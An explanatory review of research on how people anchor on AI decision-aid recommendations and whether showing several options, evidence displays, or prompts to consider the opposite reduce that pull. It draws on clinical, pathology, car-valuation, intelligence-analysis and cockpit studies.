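# Showing several options or evidence instead of a single AI recommendation to reduce anchoring

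## What is anchoring on an AI recommendation, and what can be shown instead?

An AI decision aid is a program that uses the facts of a case to suggest an answer, such as a diagnosis or a risk score, to a person who makes the final decision. Most aids give a single recommendation, with or without an explanation. People tend to start from that recommendation and adjust too little, even when it is wrong. Psychologists call this anchoring. Designers have tried to reduce it by showing several candidate answers, the evidence for each, or an argument against the recommendation.

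In an invented example, a 45-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with shortness of breath, a slight cough and chest pain that sharpens when she breathes in. Her pulse is 110, and she has no fever or leg swelling. She could have a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in an artery of the lung), pneumonia or muscular chest pain. The system starts by giving each diagnosis an equal prior probability of one in three. After taking the findings into account, it gives 60% to pulmonary embolism, 30% to pneumonia and 10% to muscular chest pain. Since the priors were equal, the findings must be twice as probable under embolism as under pneumonia, and six times as probable as under muscular pain.

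### Anchoring and confirmation bias

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In its pure form, people see a random number before a question and their estimates shift towards it, even though it carries no information about the answer. The usual explanation is that people adjust away from the anchor and stop at the first answer that seems plausible. Stopping early saves effort, so some psychologists regard it as a reasonable trade of accuracy for time.

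Anchoring happens when an answer seen first pulls a later judgment towards it by more than the information in that answer justifies. Unlike a random number, an AI recommendation carries information, so a doctor should move some way towards it. Only the excess movement is bias, and it is hard to measure.

Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, place anchoring in the first weighing of information and confirmation bias afterwards, when a doctor who already favours a diagnosis orders tests that would support it and discounts findings that don't fit. The favoured diagnosis can be the doctor's own or one that somebody suggested. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, notes that users may discount a recommendation that contradicts their own first assumption and grow more confident when it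 agrees.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, put the difference into a formula for choosing between two answers:

odds = (ratio from the findings)^α × (ratio from the AI's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

An unbiased person has all three exponents at 1. Anchoring is β above 1, too much weight on the AI; confirmation bias is γ above 1, too much weight on the prior belief. Take the chest-pain patient and leave muscular pain aside. The system favours embolism over pneumonia by 2 to 1. Suppose the doctor's own examination favours pneumonia by 3 to 1 and she had no prior leaning. With β = 1 she ends at 3 to 2 for pneumonia. With β = 2 the system's 2 counts as 4, and she ends at 4 to 3 for embolism. (The formula treats her reading and the system's as independent, which is generous when both rest on the same findings.)

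The two biases also call for different remedies. Martínez and Martínez suggest countering anchoring by delaying the decision or offering alternative reference points. For confirmation bias, they recommend more laborious work, such as deliberately searching for evidence against the leading diagnosis. They also criticize many experiments for failing to distinguish the two biases, because researchers didn't ask the doctors what they suspected before showing them the suggestion.

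### How researchers measure the pull

For numerical judgments the usual method is to ask twice. A person gives an estimate alone, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the distance moved divided by the distance available:

weight of advice = (final − own) / (advice − own)

It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it whole. The ratio has no value when the advice equals the person's own estimate, so researchers often fit a regression over many judgments instead:

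final estimate = b₀ + b₁ × own earlier estimate + b₂ × AI's advice

Here b₂ is the pull of the advice with the person's own view held fixed.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied this regression to estimates from 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then again two weeks later with a working AI model's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

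Over the 560 assisted judgments, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44. An expert who had said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would give a final estimate of about 28.6% (0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, leaving out the constant). That shift could matter because one kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells. Under the countdown, the weight of the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and that of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

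The average error still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But of the 67 times the experts crossed the 25% threshold in the AI's direction, 38 turned a correct judgment into a wrong one and 29 did the reverse. The harmful moves were no more frequent under time pressure, but their average error was larger, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4.

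Whether a weight of 0.44 is too much depends on how good the advice was. Rosbach and colleagues cite a rule that moving halfway towards advice is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, and 0.44 is less than half. They call the anchoring moderate partly because people typically move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice. The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away, so they discounted the worse advice but did not ignore it.

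However, no expert in the study repeated the task without the AI. A second look at an image would correct some first-round errors by itself, and because the AI's predictions also track the truth, part of that correction would appear in the regression as influence from the AI. The experts' greater reliance on the AI under the countdown could also be reasonable, since their unaided estimates got worse under time pressure. The study is good evidence that an AI's number substantially changes experienced people's estimates, but it doesn't establish how much of that change is excessive.

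### Following wrong advice for good reasons

In many AI experiments, people answer questions that have a right answer instead of making numerical estimates, and researchers count how often they follow the AI when it is wrong. For example, if the AI is wrong about 20 of a doctor's 100 patients, the researchers count how many of those 20 wrong recommendations the doctor follows.

- Overreliance is the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the person's final answer matches that advice. If she ends up with the aid's wrong diagnosis in 8 of the 20, it is 8 / 20 = 40%.
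- Under-reliance is the share of cases with correct AI advice in which the final answer differs from it. If she departs from the aid in 12 of the other 80, it is 12 / 80 = 15%.
- The Brier score grades probabilities: it is the mean squared gap between what a person stated and what turned out to be true, and lower is better. A doctor who gives embolism 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the patient has one and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if not.

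Overreliance in this sense is a behaviour that can have several causes. The doctor may have reached the same wrong diagnosis before she looked at the screen. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a stricter definition that counts only people who were right at first and switched to the wrong advice. Researchers have not settled on either definition. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found ten that judged people only by their final answers and ten that also took the first answer into account.

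A person can also follow wrong advice because trusting the aid is sensible on average. Suppose the aid is right for 80 of 100 patients, a doctor alone is right for 70, and she can't tell when the aid is wrong. Her best policy is to follow it every time. She will then be right for 80 patients, but her overreliance will be 100% because she will follow all 20 of the aid's wrong recommendations.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer. They divide the person's shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. They applied this method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission test questions with an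 AI about as accurate as themselves. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but nearly all their loss came from failing to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. If that holds elsewhere, a display that only makes people trust the AI less will barely improve their decisions.

The two explanations are hard to separate in practice. Rastogi and colleagues measure anchoring by how often people agree with the AI. They had 47 online workers predict whether students would pass a class. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. Slow adjustment away from an anchor would produce this pattern. But the researchers had also told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and agreeing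 with it is reasonable for someone who believes that and has only 10 seconds to decide.

Varying only whether people see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own prediction is a cleaner test, since the information stays the same. Fogliato and colleagues did this with predictions of re-arrest. One group saw the recommendation together with the case, and the other made a prediction first and then revised it after seeing the recommendation. They found no clear difference in accuracy or error rates. Guo and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, think that conclusion should be re-examined because the best attainable score differed between the two groups.

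### Six displays for one patient

Adding an explanation to the single recommendation, the obvious first remedy, has a poor record. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Results like these have led to interest in changing what the aid shows in the first place. For the woman with chest pain, the doctor might see any of the following.

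| Format | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Single recommendation | "Pulmonary embolism (60%)." |
| Unranked list | "Consider: muscular chest pain, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism." |
| Ranked list | "1. Pulmonary embolism (60%). 2. Pneumonia (30%). 3. Muscular chest pain (10%)." |
| Prediction set | "Pulmonary embolism or pneumonia. Sets like this contain the correct diagnosis in 90% of cases." |
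| Evidence for and against | "Pulmonary embolism: for, breathlessness and fast pulse; against, no leg swelling. Pneumonia: for, cough and breathlessness; against, no fever. Muscular chest pain: for, pain on breathing in; against, fast pulse." |
| Written objection | "Pulmonary embolism (60%). Against this: her legs are not swollen, and pneumonia would explain the cough." |

The unranked list, which doctors call a differential list, hides the system's preference, while the ranked list shows it through the order and, here, the percentages. A prediction set is a group of candidate answers that contains the correct one at a rate the designer chooses. With a target of 90%, the set here includes the two leading diagnoses (60% + 30%) and leaves out muscular pain. Hypothesis-driven support, the fifth format, shows evidence on each option without recommending one. Some versions also give each finding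 a number, called its weight of evidence. The objection format keeps the recommendation and adds a devil's advocate, a person or program that argues against a proposal whatever its merits. Instead of a written objection, the doctor can get a simple prompt to consider the opposite, that is, to look for reasons why the first answer could be wrong.

### Why more options might help, and why they might not

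The argument for these formats is that an anchor keeps people from thinking of alternatives. A doctor who reads "pulmonary embolism" may never ask whether the cough matters, but if the screen also shows pneumonia, she doesn't have to think of it herself. These formats should also make people less certain, and certainty seems to go together with reliance. In the pathology study, the experts felt more confident with the AI than without it, and they relied on it more in the judgments where they felt most confident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers a similar hint, since participants who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI and those who used its explanations reported relying more. Both findings are correlations, and people who are already wary of the AI may be more likely to check the evidence.

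A longer display takes more time to read, however, and adds to the demands of the task. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people rely on a model's output without checking it when a task demands more than they can process. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode wrong advice less often when researchers split one combined piece of advice into its parts.

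Showing several answers can also create new anchors. A doctor may anchor on the top item in a ranked list, or consider only the two diagnoses in a prediction set when the patient has a third. She may also pick whichever option matches what she already thought, which replaces anchoring with confirmation bias. Something like this happened in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams answered questions with advice from two AI systems. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other was right, the team failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5% of the time. Disagreement between the AIs also made teams less likely to switch answers in general. They switched 82% of the time when both systems gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the two disagreed, even if one of them was right.

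That last figure points to the loss in accuracy from showing an unranked list. Anchoring on a correct answer does no harm, as Rastogi and colleagues note, and a good aid is correct most of the time. Suppose the system's percentages are sound and 100 patients arrive with the same findings as the woman with chest pain. A doctor who always accepts the single recommendation would be right for about 60 of them, while one who has to guess from the unranked list would be right for about 33. To match the single recommendation's accuracy, the doctor with the list would have to get about 27 more patients right through her own examination.

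## Does considering the opposite reduce anchoring when no machine is involved?

A designer who wants to keep the accuracy of a good recommendation can leave it on the screen and ask the doctor to argue against it. Psychologists have tested such instructions without AI since about 1980. People who named reasons against an anchor usually moved away from it, but the samples were small, and the same instruction can make an accurate judgment less accurate.

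### From "be fair" to "consider the opposite"

Considering the opposite grew out of research on overconfidence. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people two-choice general-knowledge questions and asked how likely it was that their answer was right. Some people also had to write down every reason they could think of for and against both answers. People who listed reasons against their chosen answer became less confident in it.

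In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed this strategy as a general remedy for bias. They traced several biases to people's neglect of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a failure Francis Bacon had already noticed. One of their two experiments examined how people take in new evidence on a social issue, and the other examined how they test an impression of somebody's personality. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility stand out. In both experiments, this corrected more bias than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

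Asking people to be fair makes it more obvious what the experimenter hopes to see than asking them to consider the opposite does, so a wish to please can't easily explain the result. More likely, people who want to be fair don't know what to do differently until someone gives them a procedure. But both experiments concerned people's existing beliefs, so they are evidence about confirmation bias. The main evidence on anchoring comes from a study involving a used car.

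### Sixty car experts and a customer's price

In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000), an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years in the trade. He pretended to wonder whether a small dent was worth repairing and gave the car's mileage and year. He told half of the experts that he thought the car should sell for about 5,000 German marks, and the other half about 2,800. Then he asked whether that was too high or too low.

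Half the experts then heard that a friend of his had called the price too high (or too low), and he asked them for arguments against that price. Finally, every expert estimated the car's value with the car in front of them. The average estimates below are in marks, and each comes from 15 experts.

| | Customer suggested 5,000 | Customer suggested 2,800 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
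| Arguments against the price | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

Naming arguments cut the gap by two-thirds, an estimated 696 marks, but there were so few experts that the size of the reduction is very uncertain. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 1,370 marks, so the true reduction could be close to zero or larger than the whole original gap.

It is also unclear whether the estimates became more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. The experts who heard 5,000 and named no arguments estimated 3,563, which is within that range, while those who argued against 5,000 estimated 3,130, which is below it. Arguing against 2,800 moved estimates towards the range. On these figures, the instruction improved accuracy in the 2,800 group and may have reduced it in the 5,000 group. Every expert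 heard a price first, so the study can't show what they would have estimated without one.

Mussweiler and colleagues argue that politeness doesn't explain the effect. A mechanic might go along with 5,000 marks to be polite, then give his real opinion when asked for objections. But valuing a car above the customer's guess wouldn't offend him, and arguing against the low price still raised estimates. Experts who named more arguments against the high price tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.39, just short of the usual standard for significance). The low price showed no reliable link, perhaps because the experts found only 1.33 arguments against it on average, compared with 2.67 against the high one.

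### What an anchor brings to mind

Mussweiler and colleagues cite experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning about the direction of the bias made any difference to anchoring. If people anchored only because they adjusted too little, trying harder should have helped. Mussweiler and colleagues instead prefer an account called selective accessibility, which Strack and Mussweiler had tested earlier in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997).

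Suppose someone asks a woman whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. According to this account, she first tests the possibility that it costs exactly 40,000 by recalling facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes. Those facts are still fresh in her mind when she makes her estimate, so she relies on them. In support of this account, *Overlap of accessible information and anchoring* (2016) describes evidence that people recognized words associated with luxury cars more quickly after comparing the average car price with a high anchor.

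Thinking of reasons against the anchor should then bring to mind the facts she overlooked, even when the anchor is a random number. Chapman and Johnson, whose work Mussweiler and colleagues summarize, asked people whether the chance of a Republican winning the next US presidential election was above or below the last two digits of their social security number. Before giving their own estimate, people listed one reason why a Republican would win, one reason why a Republican would not, or no reason. Estimates shifted toward the digits when people gave no reason or one that agreed with the anchor, but the digits had no significant effect when the reason went against the anchor.

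A second study by Mussweiler and colleagues complicates the evidence. They asked 31 students about two German politicians' chances, including Chancellor Helmut Kohl's chance of winning the next election. The students first compared each chance with 20% or 80%, after being told that something like a wheel of fortune had picked the number. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none.

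Without arguments, estimates were 0.76 standard deviations higher after the high anchor than after the low one. The gap was 0.77 among students who argued that the event would happen and 0.41 among those who argued that it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments raised or lowered estimates overall but didn't reliably change the anchor's effect.

Counter-arguments therefore seem to push estimates away from the anchor, and this push may be stronger or weaker than the anchor's own effect. Students who argued against a high anchor ended 0.26 standard deviations below the average, while those who argued against a low anchor ended 0.12 above it, the reverse of the usual order. With about ten students in each group, that may be noise. But Mussweiler and colleagues warn that correcting for an influence that isn't there can make an accurate judgment worse. The same risk arises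 when a recommendation is right and the doctor hasn't given it too much weight.

Researchers have since challenged both explanations of anchoring. Štěpán Bahník argued in a 2021 paper that an anchor does not activate examples associated with its value, which contradicts selective accessibility. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence of the one-directional adjustment from an anchor that the older explanation requires. The instruction may still work if both explanations are wrong, but it is harder to predict where.

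### Do people simply split the difference?

Someone who considers two opposed answers and settles in between may just have averaged them, without thinking any better. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested this with a related bias, in which people who explain how an outcome could happen then think it more likely. The standard remedy is to have them explain the opposite outcome too. Hirt and Markman considered three reasons why that might work.

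- Splitting the difference: people average the two outcomes they have explained, and they remain confident.
- Uncertainty: people no longer know what to think, so they mark the middle of the scale and feel less confident.
- Simulation: the second explanation makes people realize that the matter is less predictable than they thought. They go on to imagine further possibilities, including some that nobody asked them about, and settle on the one that comes most easily.

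With only two possible outcomes, all three can lead to the same answer, so Hirt and Markman used a question with three possible outcomes. They analysed the answers of 307 students who had read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter and seen each one's responses to a risk-taking test. The researchers had balanced these responses to show no relationship between risk-taking and success. Some students explained only one of three possibilities: that risk-takers might make better firefighters, that they might make worse ones, or that risk-taking might not matter. Others explained two of these in turn.

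All the students then rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship. Those who had explained nothing averaged 8.24. Explaining only "better" raised the average to 10.12, explaining only "worse" lowered it to 5.87, and explaining only "doesn't matter" left it nearly unchanged at 8.10. In the table below, the splitting column averages the two relevant single-explanation ratings, and the last column gives the results for each of the two orders in which students wrote their explanations.

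| Explanations | If people split the difference | If people are uncertain | If people simulate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better and worse | 8.0 | 7 | about 8.2 | 8.69 and 8.93 |
| Better and doesn't matter | 9.1 | 7 | about 8.2 | 8.38 and 8.57 |
| Worse and doesn't matter | 7.0 | 7 | about 8.2 | 8.24 and 8.46 |

Every pair of explanations brought the students' ratings back to roughly what they would have been with no explanation. These students were no less confident than the others, which counts against uncertainty as the mechanism, although *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) still lists it as a suggested one. Students who had written two explanations mentioned an average of 1.58 possible relationships when they justified their ratings, compared with 1.29 for those who had written one. They were as likely to mention a relationship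 they had not explained as one they had.

In a second study, students predicted the winner of a football match between two invented schools, Norwood and Medway. Some explained both a narrow Norwood win and a convincing one. If people needed to consider a Medway win to reduce their bias, this should have strengthened the bias towards Norwood. Students who explained only a convincing Norwood win favoured Norwood by 0.58 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 for those who explained nothing. For students who explained both versions, the figure was 0.01.

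Yet when these students recalled the facts about the teams, their memories still favoured Norwood more than those of students who had explained nothing. Their judgment recovered without a balanced memory of the evidence, which is hard to square with the idea that counter-arguments work by restoring missing facts. (The bias here came from explaining an outcome, so the result doesn't settle how anchoring works.)

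The alternative people consider need not be the opposite, which is useful to know when choosing what to put on a screen. A doctor who is leaning towards pulmonary embolism could think about pneumonia instead of looking for reasons why it isn't embolism. But Hirt and Markman found in a third study that the alternative has to be plausible. Implausible options can even make the leading answer seem more likely, because it looks strong beside them. Hirt and Markman's students also had to write an explanation. Reading "pneumonia" in a list takes much less thought than working out how pneumonia could cause a patient's symptoms.

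### When ten alternatives are worse than two

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that considering many alternatives helped less than considering a few in reducing hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one would have seen it coming. They had students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British won and others that the Gurkhas won. The researchers then asked the students to list either two or ten ways the losing side could have won.

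In the first experiment, with 56 students, those who listed two ways gave the losing side a 45% chance of having won, while those who had to find ten gave it 24%. Students who had read no outcome gave either side about 55%. In a second experiment, 79 students judged how likely the actual result would have seemed beforehand.

| What students knew and did | Average probability of the actual result |
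|---|---|
| Did not know the result | 48% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew it, asked for two ways it could have gone differently | 54% |
| Knew it, asked for ten | 68% |

The researchers think students treated the difficulty of the task as evidence. A student who struggles to think of a seventh way for the Gurkhas to win concludes that there can't be many, and that the British were bound to win. Students asked for ten ways did find the task much harder than those asked for two, with median difficulty ratings of 6 and 3 on a seven-point scale.

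Two related studies support this reading. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, Sanna and Schwarz (2003) asked people for either four or twelve ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently. Being asked for twelve made the bias worse, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, Sanna, Schwarz and Small created a feeling of effort more directly by having people contract their brow muscles while they considered alternative outcomes. These people also rated the known outcome as more likely.

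Asking for only two alternatives did not backfire, but it helped little. The drop from 58% to 54% in the table is small enough to be due to chance.

The car experts who found more arguments against the high price moved further from it, which seems to contradict these findings. But they had no quota and could stop when they ran out of arguments, on average before the third, so they had less reason to draw conclusions from the difficulty of finding more. The practical advice is to ask for a few reasons and let people stop there. This kind of backfire also seems less likely when a screen supplies the alternatives, because the doctor doesn't have to struggle to find them, though none of these experiments tested that.

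### A larger test with supplier ratings

*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (Wong, 2024) tested the instruction to consider the opposite on 408 people, nearly seven times as many as in the car study. Participants saw a supplier's past score on one dimension, either high or low, and then rated its recent performance on several dimensions, including that one. Some gave reasons against the past score before rating. Participants were not asked whether the supplier deserved more or less than that score, so the task was closer to ordinary work than most anchoring experiments.

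Considering the opposite had small effects on some ratings and none on others. The average cost rating was 5.75 with the exercise and 6.21 without it, a difference of about 0.33 standard deviations. In the car study, arguing against the high price shifted the experts' estimates by about 0.66 standard deviations, going by the published statistics. Small studies that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate effects, so the smaller effect may be the better guide, although the tasks differ considerably.

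Wong recommends considering the opposite only against high anchors. For low anchors, Wong would instead have raters imagine the best and worst possible suppliers and give them the top and bottom scores before rating the real supplier.

This second exercise rests on another theory of anchoring, scale distortion, in which seeing a number first changes how people read the rating scale. For example, a 7 looks modest to someone who has just seen a 9. If this theory is right, thinking of reasons against the anchor would not address the cause of the bias, because the anchor does not distort which facts come to mind.

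Some of the pull that Wong measured may also have been reasonable, since a supplier's past score is a clue to its present quality.

### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have turned the advice to consider alternatives into a procedure. Richards Heuer, who spent his career at the CIA, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses to keep analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then takes one piece of evidence at a time and marks whether it is consistent with each hypothesis. For the woman with chest pain from the earlier example, part of the matrix might look like this.

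| Finding | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia | Muscular pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain on breathing in | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Pulse of 110 | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Slight cough | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| No fever | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| No leg swelling | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The first row shows why Heuer wanted analysts to work across the matrix. A doctor who suspects embolism may count the pain as support, but the pain fits all three diagnoses, so it can't help her choose. Heuer also told analysts to favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Here that rules out muscular pain, which has two inconsistencies, and leaves embolism and pneumonia tied with one each.

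The example ends in a tie because a simple count treats every inconsistency as equally serious, even though the findings taken together are twice as probable under embolism as under pneumonia. Many patients with embolism don't have swollen legs, so the absence of swelling is only weak evidence against embolism. An analyst can allow for this by judging how much each finding matters, but then the result depends on the same judgment that the matrix was meant to constrain.

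Controlled tests have been discouraging. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with several hypotheses. Some had been trained in the method and were asked to use it, but they didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there were signs that it could make judgments less consistent and less accurate.

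Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used a harder, more realistic task in which the evidence came from sources of varying reliability. Their 227 participants gave probabilities for two hypotheses in each of six cases. Participants who used the matrix gave probabilities that were no more logically consistent than those of participants who used no special method. Both groups changed their probabilities less in response to the evidence than probability theory requires.

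Neither experiment measured anchoring, because neither began by showing people a suggested answer. But they are evidence against the assumption that comparing hypotheses more thoroughly will produce better judgments. The car experts only had to say what was wrong with one price, while the analysts had to judge every piece of evidence against every hypothesis and then combine the results themselves.

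## What did cockpit and military studies find when an aid did not issue a single command?

Pilots and air-defence crews rarely have time to fill in a matrix of hypotheses, so the designers of their decision aids have to work out how much of the choice to leave to the computer. Since 1990, researchers have compared aids that recommend an action with aids that only describe the situation. Both kinds helped when they were right. Wrong information did harm, but wrong recommendations generally did more.

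### From every option to one

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles from a distance. Their report contains a ten-level scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Engineers usually quote a later wording, which Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000. Its first four levels are:

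1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the choice to a few.
4. It suggests one.

From level 5 upwards, the computer also carries out the decision, at level 5 only if the person approves and at level 10 without consulting anyone. The 1978 wording differed slightly but already separated working out the options from suggesting one. An aid that shows a doctor only "pulmonary embolism" is at level 4, and an unranked list of diagnoses is at level 2 or 3. A ranked list falls between levels 3 and 4, because the doctor can infer from its order what the computer would have suggested.

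The scale does not cover aids that show facts without listing options. Cockpit researchers call this kind of aid a status display. It might show a pilot that ice has formed on the tail, while a command display would show what to do about it.

### Ice on the wing or ice on the tail

In a simulated air-defence task in 1990, William Crocoll and Bruce Coury gave some participants status information about an aircraft's identity and others a recommendation about whether to engage it. An imperfect aid harmed performance more when it gave a recommendation.

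Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made the comparison with working pilots in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Ice can make either the wing or the tail of an aircraft stall, and the two emergencies call for nearly opposite responses. Lowering the nose is the right response to a wing stall but makes a tail stall worse. Pilots also find it hard to tell which they have. In a survey described in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), 93% of 386 airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but they can't see the tail from the cockpit.

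In the experiment, 27 commercial pilots flew a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display recommending a response. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with none. The aids were right 70% of the time.

Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots with no aid when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than the unaided pilots, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The comparison with unaided pilots separates the harm done by the aid from the difficulty of the emergency.

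Sarter co-wrote both accounts of the study, but their advice differs slightly. The original paper recommends status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for urgent problems such as a stall, where an immediate response may be worth the risk of sometimes getting it wrong. They would keep status displays for when there is more time or a wrong action would have very serious consequences. Their advice seems more sensible, because a correct diagnosis is of little use to a pilot who has no time to act on it. Whether a status display is better overall also depends on how often the aid is wrong and how serious each mistake is.

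### Thirty pilots and four storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied a slower task, rerouting an airliner in flight to avoid bad weather. They gave each of 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, one of three versions of a planning program. All three had the same weather and wind maps and calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route on the screen.

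- **Sketching:** the pilot drew each route himself, one leg at a time.
- **On request:** he could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** the computer displayed a route at the start that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. The pilot could still draw or request others.

Ten pilots used each version, and all planned the same four flights in the same order. The table shows how many pilots in each group chose the computer's route. For flights 2 and 4, it counts any route on the same side of the storm as the computer's.

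| Flight | The computer's route | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North of the storm, reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | North of the storm, clearly faster | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Between two severe storms, poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | North of the storm, faster but less cautious | 5 | 5 | 7 |

A good suggestion could have saved some pilots fuel and time on Flight 2. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Three pilots in the sketching group never opened the wind map.

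On flight 3, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it initially proposed an eastern route between two large thunderstorms that could have grown and merged. A western route was safer. Four of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion chose the eastern route, an overreliance rate of 40%. But so did one of the ten pilots who drew their own routes without a suggestion.

A gap of three pilots is weak evidence. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for it, and by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. The benefit of the suggestion on flight 2 has better statistical support. The stakes also differed. A poor choice on flight 2 wasted some fuel and a few minutes, while the poor choice on flight 3 took the aircraft close to severe storms.

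### Why pilots with an alternative still took the bad route

The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and their comments showed that on flight 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group. The automatic group, which saw the computer's suggestion first, still chose the poor route most often.

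Several of the pilots produced the western route but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then returned to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was around that route. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

This looks more like anchoring than blind obedience. The pilots started from the computer's route, and an alternative had to be free of faults to replace it. Hirt and Markman's students became less biased when they explained a plausible alternative, but these pilots found one themselves and some still rejected it. They didn't examine the two routes equally hard. Showing a second option may do little good if people look for faults only in the option that the computer didn't recommend.

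However, Layton and colleagues think that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation, and the results from flight 1 support their view. Pilots who drew a route leg by leg had to zoom in on the point where they would turn towards their destination. There they could see how close the shorter path came to the storm, and six of the ten chose a wider route. Most of the pilots with a computed route looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. The sketching version may have made pilots more careful by making them look closely at the turn, rather than by preventing anchoring.

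Drawing routes by hand did not always prevent poor choices, though. On flight 3, one pilot in the sketching group went around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another arrived at the computer's poor route on his own. He chose one waypoint at a time, always avoiding the nearest storm, so he never compared the eastern and western routes.

Layton and colleagues therefore suggest that the computer should work out the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. The pilot wouldn't have to search for routes but would still have to look at the weather to pick one. They didn't test this design, and they warn that pilots might fixate on the computer's routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of the computer's routes is poor.

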